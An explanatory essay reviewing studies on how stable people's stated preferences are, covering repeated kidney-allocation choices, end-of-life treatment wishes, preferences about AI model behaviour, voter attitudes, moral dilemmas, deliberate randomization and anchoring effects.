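Moral choices can look more like the father's choice of stroller, because people have to weigh several features of two options against each other. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Designers of AI tools often use surveys like this to learn people's moral views, and they usually ask only once.

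Each session contained 60 scenarios, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the scenarios appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which side of the screen each patient appeared on, to make the pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

Stability here means the share of showings in which a person chose the patient they chose more often. Someone who picked the same patient on 8 showings out of 10 would be 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin would usually score a little higher, because one patient would tend to come out ahead by luck. In the second study, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, up to 20 times in total, and a coin-tosser would have averaged about 59%.

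Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, the first patient stood to gain 20 years of life and the second 10. The first was also less obese, had an elderly dependant and would be able to work after the operation. Both had waited equally long. Nearly everyone chose the first patient. Average stability on the easy pairs in the second study ranged from 99.0% to 99.6%.

The other three pairs divided people. In one, Patient A would gain 25 years rather than 20 and had two elderly dependants rather than one, but Patient B had waited two years longer and could work three times as many hours. About 63% of choices went to Patient A. Average stability was 85.8% on this pair, and 86.4% and 87.9% on the other two. The pairs meant to be controversial in the first study turned out to be less so, and their stability ranged from 89.7% to 95.3%.

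If everyone had been exactly 86% stable, about 24% would have changed their answer between two askings, as with the parents who each said "light" 86% of the time. But stability varied widely, with some people at 50% and others at 100%, which lowers the figure to about 20%. A researcher who had asked these people only twice would probably have reported that a fifth of them changed their choice.

Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs, although that is a demanding standard when someone gives up to 120 answers. Slips of the hand probably don't explain much of the inconsistency, because people in the second study saw a confirmation window after every choice and went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time.

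Boerstler and colleagues also examined whether people weighed the patients' features the same way from one session to the next. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for each of the 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on about 80% of their predictions, compared with about 73% for models of two different people.

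That small difference understates how much more people resemble themselves than they resemble strangers, for two reasons. First, a model fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise. When Boerstler and colleagues applied the same procedure to an imaginary person who always followed the same rule, agreement between sessions was only about 89%, so only about 9 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement need explaining. Second, the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, so noise affected them less than it affected the models of single sessions.

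In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with many more people. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. This time, the patients differed in up to eight ways, including past crimes and the chance that their bodies would reject the kidney. Again, six pairs appeared twice in every session.

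On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice over three sessions would depart from their "usual" choice about 34% of the time, so the rate for the most difficult pairs was more than half what random choice would produce.

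Keswani and colleagues distinguish *response stability* from *model stability*. Response stability is how often a person gives their usual answer to a repeated pair. To measure model stability, they fitted a model to each session's answers, as Boerstler and colleagues had done, then calculated how often the models' predictions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance much as kappa does.

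A person's responses can be unstable even when their model is stable, and their model can change without affecting their responses. Someone might give waiting time and years of life the same weight in every session, yet change her answer to a pair in which those two considerations almost cancel out. Someone else might start to care much more about past crimes but give the same answers to all six repeated pairs, because none of them was close enough for the change to matter.

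By splitting people at the median on each measure, Keswani and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

- 147 people had stable responses and stable models. They relied on few features from the start, and relied increasingly on the one that mattered most to them.
- 49 had stable responses but unstable models. They also came to rely more on their most important feature, but they began with more complicated models.
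- 55 had unstable responses but stable models. They took many features into account and went on doing so in much the same way.
- 153 had unstable responses and unstable models. They used the most features, and the weight they gave to each one changed considerably between sessions.

A split at the median puts about half of the people on the "unstable" side however consistent the whole group is, so these numbers don't show how common each pattern is in general. It is also hard to tell why someone falls into a particular group. Random answers make a person's weights appear to change, so the 153 could include careless people as well as people who were rethinking what mattered.

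The people who simplified their decisions are just as hard to interpret. Each session took about 22 minutes, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that some people may have tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most. Others may have discovered through practice what they thought was important. Tiredness would make their later answers less considered than their earlier ones, while practice would make them more considered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers would also have to collect people's reasons.

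### Treatment near the end of life

Doctors encourage patients to record which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The record is useful only if the patient would still want the same treatments when doctors use it, so for decades medical researchers have repeatedly asked patients the same questions.

The two main reviews of end-of-life preferences seem to contradict each other. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues found 24 studies with enough data to calculate how many preferences stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences did. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (2025), Murali, Poco and Malhotra reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of these, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences, and Murali and colleagues concluded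 that such preferences are unstable.

Much of the disagreement could come from how researchers count changes. Murali and colleagues classed patients as unstable if they changed their answer at least once during a study, and used the highest figure when a study reported several. Patients answered more than twice in nearly half of the studies they included, and as many as seven times in some. If patients' preferences never changed but they gave an uncharacteristic answer 10% of the time, 18% would appear to have changed after being asked twice, and 52% would appear to have changed at least once after being asked seven times.

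Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, the share of patients who changed their preferences was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional time they were asked. This share can also rise within one group of patients. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues followed 104 people whose doctors expected them to live for six months or less. After one month, 81% still had the same preference, but only 68% kept it through every monthly follow-up.

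Asking more often also picks up real changes that don't last. About two weeks after discharge, people over 65 who spent more than two days in hospital tend to want life-sustaining treatment less than they did before. Several months later, their wishes have almost returned to their earlier level. The drop is larger for resuscitation and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments. Someone who interviewed these people only once a year could easily miss it and describe their preferences as stable.

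Studies that ask people only twice can find fairly high stability over long periods. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), researchers in Granada asked 85 people aged 65 or over whether they would want treatment in six illness scenarios. Eighteen months later, 86% had not changed their preferences.

Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used a much larger American survey of older adults. Participants reported whether their living will, a document recording their wishes about future treatment, included a request to limit that treatment. Over eight years, 700 of 5,646 people, or about 12%, changed their answer at least once. This probably understates how many changed their minds, because people can do so without rewriting their living will.

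People are steadier about some things than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to extending their lives stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with at least 80% for the five other preferences, such as being comfortable or remaining independent. This is partly because nearly everyone wanted to be comfortable, which left less room for answers to vary. People were also most likely to say they didn't know when asked about extending life.

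Judgments about extreme situations can also be unstable. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary, describes a study in which Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues asked older adults whether they considered various states of health, including being in a coma and living with chronic, uncontrolled pain, better or worse than death. For four of the five most severe states, between a quarter and a third of the people who first said "worse than death" later said "better". These figures exclude people who first said "better", so they don't show how often the whole group changed their answers. They still suggest that a firm-sounding answer about an unfamiliar condition can change easily.

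In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found 40 studies of people who were mostly over 60. Just over half of the preferences measured were about treatment, so researchers know more about whether older people continue to want a particular treatment, such as a ventilator, than about whether they continue to care about the same things. Few studies followed people closely enough to learn, in their own words, why they had changed their minds, and people over 80 were poorly represented.

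### What people want from an AI model

In 2023, the PRISM project asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to write two to five sentences about how they wanted AI language models to behave. About 22 months later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 530 of them what they had written and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. Of these, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it did.

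The participants had gained a lot of experience with AI in the meantime. The share who used language models every day had risen from about 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. Preferences that lasted through that much experience seem quite robust. Someone who had asked for short, factual answers before ever using a chatbot, and later found them useless, could have said so.

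But agreeing with an old answer is much easier than producing it again. People who read their own statement may recognise it, want to appear consistent or see nothing wrong with it. It would help to compare the 92% with the share of people who would endorse a stranger's statement. That share might also be high, because hardly anyone would object to an AI model that is accurate and polite. The 92% shows that few people had come to reject what they once wrote, but not how many would have written something similar from scratch.

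Kirk and colleagues also let people edit their statements, and 46.8% did. Only 8% had not endorsed the old version, so at least 39% of all participants endorsed their statement and then changed it. The edits averaged 121 characters added, removed or replaced. That is about the length of a sentence, and the statements were only two to five sentences long, though Kirk and colleagues call the edits small.

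The themes of the statements hardly changed either. Only a wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of people to 50%. The two sets of statements weren't fully independent, though, because people were revising their old ones, and any theme they didn't bother to remove stayed in.

The method of asking can also change the answer. In the same experiment, participants talked to four AI models side by side, then ranked them and gave each a score out of 100. Their scores and rankings, given within minutes of each other, picked the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Some of the mismatches were probably near-ties. The model participants wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite even less often, only about 30% to 39% of the time.

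### Who changes, and on which questions

People's answers generally differ more after longer intervals, though the rate of change varies. In Bagaïni and colleagues' panels, correlations between repeated measurements fell substantially over time for self-descriptions and reported behaviour, and less for tasks, where they were low to begin with. Lockhart and colleagues also found more changes after longer gaps. Keswani and colleagues found only a slight effect over a few days. Murali and colleagues found no clear effect of the interval, but they compared only 15 studies, which differed in many other ways.

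People's self-reported willingness to take risks is more stable in middle age than in youth or old age. But Murali and colleagues found no study of seriously ill patients in which age predicted changes in preference, perhaps because most such patients are old. Neither review found that men and women differed much.

Patients' states of mind and circumstances better predict whether they change their answers. Murali and colleagues cite studies in which patients were more likely to change if they were distressed, depressed or recently out of hospital, or if they misunderstood how their illness was likely to progress. But Auriemma and colleagues found that seriously ill people had more stable preferences than healthier older adults, and that changes in health had no consistent effect. These findings may be compatible. Illness makes a hypothetical question real and familiar, which should steady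 a person's answer, but a new development in the illness can give them reason to revise it.

Auriemma and colleagues also found more stable preferences among patients who had planned their future care. Planning may help people make up their minds, but people who have already made up their minds may also be more willing to plan. The trials in the later review found no clear effect of planning on whether patients changed their preferences.

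A more consistent predictor is how close the choice is for the person making it. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature of a patient, then used those weights to score both patients in each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, people were less stable when the two scores were closer together (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap). This is somewhat circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped determine the weights. Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and they found the same relationship. Similarly, in one of the medical studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had no clear preference at first about where to die were the most likely to change.

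The number of differences between the patients seems to matter less than whether those differences favour the same patient. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five features, as in the controversial pairs, but people's answers were still 99% stable because most of the differences favoured one patient.

Haste doesn't explain unstable answers well either. In the second kidney study, people typically took 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice on a controversial pair and about 6 seconds when they kept to it. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower answers were less stable, with stability about 8 percentage points lower at the slow end of a person's own range than at the fast end. Close calls probably take longer and are also easier to tip either way, so taking longer need not have made people inconsistent. The least stable people were also not always the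 slowest, since the 153 people with unstable responses and models answered faster than the 55 whose models were stable.

People who took more features into account were also less stable, even after Keswani and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the pair and the time spent on it. Someone with a simple rule, such as looking only at how many years of life each patient would gain, rarely faces a close call, so she will answer very consistently. She may still think the other features matter. When Keswani and colleagues asked people who had finished all five sessions to score the importance of each feature, the scores fitted their choices least well in the two groups with the most stable responses. These people tended to say that more features mattered than they had used. This evidence is weak, because the difference was only just significant and did not appear when people ranked the features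 or described their strategy in words. If the result holds up, some of the steadiest people in the experiment were steady partly because they left out considerations they thought important.

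## Does a changed answer mean there was no real preference?

In the kidney experiments, some of the people who changed their answers most often also weighed the most features, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone hasn't thought about the question. A person who changes her answer may have had no preference and guessed, or she may have misread the question. She may also have seen good reasons on both sides, learned something new, or meant to give two different answers.

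Political scientists have argued about these possibilities since the 1960s, because elections are supposed to reflect what voters want. Christopher Achen wrote in 1975 that if voters have no meaningful opinions on policy, "democratic theory loses its starting point".

### Guessing voters or vague questions?

The argument began with Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed their answers about major political issues between interviews. Their answers from 1956 and 1960 matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year match should have been worse. Converse proposed that a minority had real opinions and kept them, while everybody else had what he called "nonattitudes" and answered more or less at random. This would explain the pattern, because random answers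 match no worse after four years than after two. The model fitted especially well for a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

Achen replied that vague questions could produce the same instability in people with stable attitudes. A voter who wants the government to find work for some unemployed people but not others could answer a question about guaranteed jobs either way, depending on how she reads it that day. When Achen statistically corrected for this kind of error, most people's attitudes looked stable.

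The two accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose a yes-or-no question divides the public evenly. In Converse's account, 60% of people might always give the same answer while 40% toss a coin each time. In Achen's, everyone might have a fixed opinion, but about 11% of answers don't match it. In both cases, 20% of people change their answer between any two askings, the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.60 however long the interval, and 70% of people give the same answer three times in a row.

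Telling Converse's version from Achen's requires asking a fourth time. In Converse's, 15% of people would then have answered "yes" twice and "no" twice, compared with 6% in Achen's. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, cite studies that interviewed people four times and found results that fit Converse's account better than they fit measurement error.

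### Voters who know where the parties stand

Freeder and colleagues also tried to separate the accounts by comparing different kinds of voter. If vague questions cause the instability, they should affect everyone, whereas if people's opinions are unsettled, those who know more about politics should give steadier answers. Earlier researchers had compared people by their general political knowledge and found mixed results. Freeder and colleagues thought a narrower kind of knowledge mattered, namely knowing which party or candidate stands on which side of an issue.

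The researchers counted people as knowing the parties' positions if they placed the parties or candidates correctly relative to each other in both interviews. In an American survey from 1972 and 1976, they combined four economic questions into one scale, which should cancel out some of the random error. The correlation between the two years' scores was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. Averages across six American and British surveys were similar, at 0.82 and 0.34. The same person also tended to be steadier on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't.

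Even knowledgeable people gave stable answers mainly when they agreed with their own party. Those who knew their party's position and disagreed with it often changed their answers, except on a few issues such as abortion and legalising marijuana. Freeder and colleagues concluded that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

This is good evidence that much of the instability lies in people's opinions and not just in the questions. But the 20% to 40% estimate doesn't measure how many people have *considered* opinions, because someone may repeat her party's position without ever having weighed it, or waver after disagreeing with her party despite having thought about the issue a good deal. The estimate may also be too low, because Freeder and colleagues identified disagreement from the first interview. Some people who seemed to disagree with their party may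 have agreed all along and misspoken, so they would appear to change their minds when they answered correctly the next time.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Someone whose answer changes may have an unsettled opinion rather than none. In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that people have conflicting thoughts, or "considerations," about political issues and answer based on whichever ones come to mind. A woman asked about raising taxes to pay for hospitals might think of her mother's long wait for an operation one month and of her own payslip the next.

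Suppose a person has ten thoughts about a tax, and seven of them favour it. If she answers from one thought picked at random, she says "yes" 70% of the time, and two of her answers differ 42% of the time. If she picks three thoughts at random and goes with the majority, she says "yes" 82% of the time, and two answers differ 30% of the time. If she goes through all ten, she says "yes" every time.

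Her changing answers are a reason to trust each one less, because each leaves out most of what she thinks. They don't show that she had no thoughts to draw on, although Converse's model would suggest that. The usual statistical corrections can't distinguish her from someone who misreads the question, because averaging answers to several questions cancels out the effects of passing thoughts as well as misreadings. Freeder and colleagues make this criticism of earlier researchers who had treated every gain in stability from averaging as a reduction in measurement error.

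### The same question twice in one sitting

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that neither missing preferences nor bad questions explain most of the instability. They usually asked people to choose between two invented political candidates, each described by a list of features, and repeated the question a few minutes later, after several similar ones. Nobody had time to learn anything relevant, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed the repeat. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 people mentioned it.

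Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. The rate seems to have been much the same for a long time. Jenke and King calculated from a 1948 survey in Elmira, New York, that between 11% and 33% of people changed how they said they would vote within a month of first being asked.

To test whether vague questions were to blame, the researchers took four questions from a major American election survey and randomly gave people either the original or an improved version. One of the originals had asked about two things at once. None of the improvements significantly changed the flip rate. The researchers also asked the same lead-in question both times, which should have brought similar thoughts to mind, but this made almost no difference either.

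Zaller and Feldman could still be right despite these tests, because one lead-in question can't control everything else a person happens to think of. Four rewordings are also a small sample, and the share of people who changed their answer varied widely between questions. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to rate their support for environmental regulation on a seven-point scale. Moving by one point counts as a change, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for a choice between two candidates. Jenke and King advise researchers to ask simpler questions.

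The flip rate doesn't refute Converse either, since he would expect 23% if 46% of people tossed a coin. Jenke and King's case against him rests mainly on earlier research showing that people have real preferences on many subjects. But most of their surveys used invented candidates, so people couldn't have had a preference between them beforehand and had to construct one each time from whatever they cared about.

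Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", randomness that comes from people themselves and would remain even if the questions were perfect. To demonstrate it, they told people how likely each option was to be better. In one experiment, Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better than Candidate B, and people voted in four such contests. Choosing A every time would have given them the best chance of being right, but 45% divided their votes. Across eight such experiments, about half of the participants did something similar.

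Many of these people may have been matching their choices to the odds, which psychologists call probability matching. If A is right 75% of the time, someone who chooses A 75% of the time will be right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, of the time, compared with 75% if she always chose A. Any two of her choices will differ with probability 37.5%, even though her beliefs about the candidates never change. But people who know they have four votes may also divide them on purpose, in which case "stochasticity" is the wrong word.

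Some of the randomness comes from inattention. When Jenke and King gave people only two seconds to choose, about half changed their answer, the same rate as tossing a coin. With six seconds, 26% did. Among people who could take as long as they liked, the rate of changed answers levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey changed their answers 34% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had not been preoccupied at all. A hasty or distracted answer is not a considered one, but hurrying can't explain the 22% that remained when people took their time.

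### Changes of mind for a reason

A person may also change her answer because she has found a reason to. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) studied how often this happens with moral dilemmas. They described six situations in which someone could save several people by causing one death, for example by diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants rated whether the character should do it on a seven-point scale, three times, six to eight days apart. The researchers changed the characters' names after the first round to make the stories harder to recognise.

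Between the first two rounds, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share that crossed was 20% for the gas dilemma and 8% for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs.

Asking a third time helps show whether a changed answer reflects a lasting change or random variation. Suppose parents are asked three times which of two strollers they prefer, and some switch between the first and second times. If they switched for a lasting reason, they should repeat their second answer. If their answers vary at random around a stable preference, half of those who switched should switch back.

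This is true even if every parent leans strongly towards light strollers. Some parents say "light" and then "heavy", and most of them will go back to "light". Others say "heavy" and then "light", and most of them will stay with "light". The two sequences are equally common, so half of the parents who changed their answer will change it back. Converse's coin-tossers would also switch back half the time. Heise's method uses the same contrast between lasting changes and temporary errors.

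In the moral dilemmas, people who had already crossed the scale had about five times the odds of crossing it between the second and third rounds as people who hadn't. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that the earlier changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that people had made them for reasons. This conclusion is probably too strong, because their figures imply, very roughly, that only a third of the judgments that had crossed the scale crossed back. Random variation would produce half, although the comparison is less exact because some people moved to the middle of the scale instead. The changes were probably a mixture of random variation and real changes of mind.

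Participants' own accounts suggest that reasons played a fairly small part. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for about 19% of the judgments that moved from one side of the scale to the other between the first two rounds. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking only weakly predicted who would change. These measures are imperfect, because people often don't know why their judgments have changed.

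Even a perfect three-round study would show only whether a change lasted, not whether there was a good reason for it. Someone can change her mind for a good reason and change it back a week later for a better one, or be talked into a bad decision and stick to it.

### Different answers on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that some people don't want to give the same answer twice, contrary to what the explanations so far have assumed. In their experiment, 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries, knowing that one of their choices, picked at random, would be played for money. In one part, the same questions came up several times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one of them. In another part, the students knew that each question would appear three times in a row, and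 71% still varied their answer to at least one.

Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, since the students had seen the same question seconds earlier. Nearly all the variation came on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. In one, the first lottery paid 38 tokens three times out of four and 77 otherwise, and the second paid 16 or 94 with equal chances. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. When the same hard question appeared three times in a row, students typically took seven seconds over their first answer and two seconds over each of the next two, about as long as it took to move the mouse. They seem to have thought about all three answers at the start.

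Afterwards, 79% of the students who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they had done so deliberately, most often to hedge or diversify. At one point, the students could also give up a token to have the computer choose for them by tossing a coin, and 29% did so at least once.

Hedging can make sense for someone who is unsure how to judge her options. Suppose a student doesn't know whether to be cautious or bold. If she is cautious, one lottery is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 2. If she is bold, the values are reversed. If she always chooses the same lottery, she could end up with the one worth 2, but choosing each half the time gives an average of 6 either way. This is a simplified version of a model that Agranov and Ortoleva discuss. A student who reasons like this has a considered preference for a mixture, and she can express it only by giving different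 answers.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) accept that people sometimes vary their answers on purpose when they know a question will be repeated, but doubt that this explains much of the instability researchers usually find. They point out that the lotteries in the hard questions were close in value, with average payouts differing by at most 7.25 tokens, compared with at least 15 in the easy questions. The students may have varied their answers because they were nearly indifferent.

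In one of their own experiments, 103 people faced each choice four times and later chose proportions for mixing the two lotteries. These proportions did not generally match how they had divided their earlier answers. In another, 221 people answered repeated questions without being told about the repeats. Most noticed, but only 31 of those who noticed said they hadn't tried to be consistent, and only 10 of the 31 mentioned hedging. People chose to pay for a coin toss 4.5% of the time when it was available.

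Deliberate variation is therefore probably common when people know a hard choice will come up again, and rare in an ordinary survey, where they have no reason to expect to answer again.

### Considered but unstable

Someone who is nearly indifferent between two options may change their answer even after careful thought. A father who has tried both strollers might think they are about equally good and hardly mind which one he gets. He could then say "light" one week and "heavy" the next without changing his judgment of either one.

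A small difference in value does not always make people waver, though. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered a choice between 98 tokens and 103, both guaranteed. Not one student varied their answer, even though the five-token difference was smaller than the difference in average payout in three of the four hard questions. Five extra tokens are enough to decide the choice when the other option has no advantage. As with the kidney patients, people are more likely to waver when each option is better in some way.

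This kind of conflict can remain however carefully someone thinks. For example, a patient might be offered an operation that would probably lengthen her life but leave her dependent on her children. She cares about both living longer and being independent, and she can't find a common scale for comparing them. She says "yes" one month and "no" the next. This is principled ambivalence, where someone has good reasons on both sides and no further reason that settles the choice.

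A small improvement to one option can help distinguish ambivalence from indifference. If the patient thought the two options were equally good, a slightly shorter hospital stay should be enough to make her choose the operation. If she is ambivalent, she will probably be as torn as before. Philosophers would call her preference incomplete, and either answer could be a considered one.

Her reasons can stay the same when her answer changes. If she explains in both months that she wants more time with her family but dreads being a burden to them, she has plainly thought about the choice. If she talks about her family in one month and has forgotten them by the next, she looks more like the woman who answered the tax question from a single passing thought. Pressing the ambivalent patient for a consistent answer could make matters worse, because the easiest way to become consistent is to ignore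 one set of reasons. Some of the steadiest people in the kidney experiments may have done this.

### Which changes count against a preference?

A changed answer counts against a preference being considered when it shows a gap in the person's thinking, for example if she guessed, hurried, or answered from one thought and overlooked the rest. If she misread the question or pressed the wrong button, the answer is unreliable, but she may still have a considered preference. A change in response to a good new reason doesn't count against her earlier preference if she had weighed what she knew at the time. There is also nothing wrong with varying an answer deliberately, or because the options are nearly equal or the reasons conflict.

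A researcher who sees only the two answers can't tell which of these happened, but the difficulty of the choice is a clue. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a person's first answer was considered, and that people without a considered preference change their answer half the time. On an easy choice, people with a considered preference might change their answer only 2% of the time, so a change would lower the probability that hers was considered from 50% to about 4%. On a very close choice, they might do so 40% of the time, so a change would lower the probability only to about 44%, and a repeated answer would raise it only to about 55%. When a choice is that close, asking the person for her reasons is likely to reveal more than asking her to choose again.

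## Can an arbitrary preference be stable?

An arbitrary preference can last. An irrelevant influence may keep producing the same answer, as when someone always prefers the light stroller because it is kept by the door. Or the influence may produce the answer only once, and the person then sticks to it. Psychologists have created such preferences in experiments, so they know the cause and can see how long the preferences last.

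### A price from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. Some of the answers led to real sales, so the students had a reason to answer seriously.

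A social security number is no reason to value a keyboard more or less, but students whose social security digits were in the highest fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. The correlation between digits and price was 0.52, so the digits accounted for about 27% of the variation in students' offers. For the other products, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.42.

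The students' prices still made sense in relation to each other. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness" because a person's prices start from an arbitrary level but differ from each other in sensible ways.

They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. Suppose a woman would consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the better one. Her number ends in 25, so she has to say whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. That is within her range, so she could answer either way. If she happens to say yes, the better bottle must now be worth more than $25 to her. Her later prices will be consistent with her first answer, and anyone who sees only those prices may think she knew all along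 what wine was worth to her.

### Practice, higher stakes and a market

The students may have known too little about the products. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues tested something that people could experience in full beforehand, a 30-second high-pitched scream played over headphones. They asked some of their 132 participants whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and did this three times for each duration.

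The people who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer. Their asking prices fell somewhat with practice, but the gap between the groups did not shrink significantly over the nine rounds. The whole experiment took about 25 minutes, so it shows that the effect persists through repetition but doesn't show whether it lasts over a longer period.

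The 50-cent group earned less, $1.53 on average compared with $2.16, but also heard less screaming, so it isn't obvious which group did better. But the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups should have disliked the noise about equally, and at least one of them was selling at the wrong price.

Making the sounds and payments ten times larger did not remove the effect. In this version, the first price people gave also affected their later ones. People who began with a 100-second sound asked for $3.78 on average, while those who began with a 600-second sound asked for $5.16, not much more for a sound six times as long. Each group then adjusted its price sensibly as the duration changed. By the end, the group that started with the short sound wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds, and the group that started with the long one wanted only $2.01 for 100 seconds. People therefore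 wanted about $2 more for the 600-second sound when it came last than when it came first.

Ariely and colleagues also had groups of six to eight students bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Bids within each group moved closer together over the nine rounds, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not converge. The 10-cent groups earned an average of 8 cents per sound, and the $1 groups earned 59 cents. Rawls treated agreement between competent judges as a reason to trust their judgment, but these bidders agreed partly because everyone in their group had started from the same number.

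In another experiment, people heard three different sounds and considered a different payment for each. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse. For the third sound, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63, even though each group had just considered the other's starting amount. If people took the amounts as information about what the sounds were worth, the first amount should have had no special influence.

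The effect also appears when no money is involved. When people had to choose between listening to the scream and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar, those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with an average of 162 seconds.

### Weaker effects in later experiments

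Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects this large. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports a similar experiment at a laboratory in Los Angeles, with similar products and a random number from a computer. When 79 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each product, the six correlations with the random number ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. When 78 students named the most they would pay, all six correlations were close to zero. Another 108 students put prices on simple lotteries, and the highest correlation was 0.08.

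Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small. They also listed several other replication attempts, some of which found weaker effects than the original and some of which found none. One team repeated the noise experiment and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Across all such experiments, the average effect is moderate and smaller than the early ones suggested.

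People may be more willing to rely on their social security number than on a number a computer generated at random. In an experiment by Chapman and Johnson (1999), a third of participants said they thought their social security number was informative. Ioannidis (2023) tested this by varying how much people knew about where a number had come from, and found that their valuations depended on how informative they thought it was. People who wrongly believe a number is informative are mistaken about the facts, but they aren't ignoring reasons altogether.

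The gap between $16 and $56 is therefore a poor guide to how much an arbitrary number usually changes what people will pay. A much smaller effect could still matter for stability if it lasted.

### Eight weeks later

Most anchoring experiments end within the hour. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) followed people for up to eight weeks. In their first main study, 150 students each drew a random price between $0 and $99 and said whether they would pay it for each of six items, including a keyboard, an art book and a restaurant dinner. They then named the most they would pay for each item, and named it again four or eight weeks later.

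Each extra dollar in the random price raised students' offers by 24 cents at first and by 12 cents in the final session. Someone who had drawn $90 would therefore offer about $19 more than someone who had drawn $10, and would still offer about $10 more weeks later. Most of the drop happened in the first week, and the effect was no weaker after eight weeks than after four. In two further online studies, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained after one week.

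Memory doesn't seem to explain this. Only 41 of the 146 students who tried to recall their random price got it right, and it had not influenced them detectably more than it had influenced the rest. In the first week of the second study, half the participants said only whether they would buy each product at the random price. They named their own prices a week later. The random price affected them as much as it affected people who had already named a price, so they can't have been repeating an earlier figure. They could still have tried to be consistent with their earlier yes or no, but the random price had, if anything, more effect on people whose own prices contradicted that answer.

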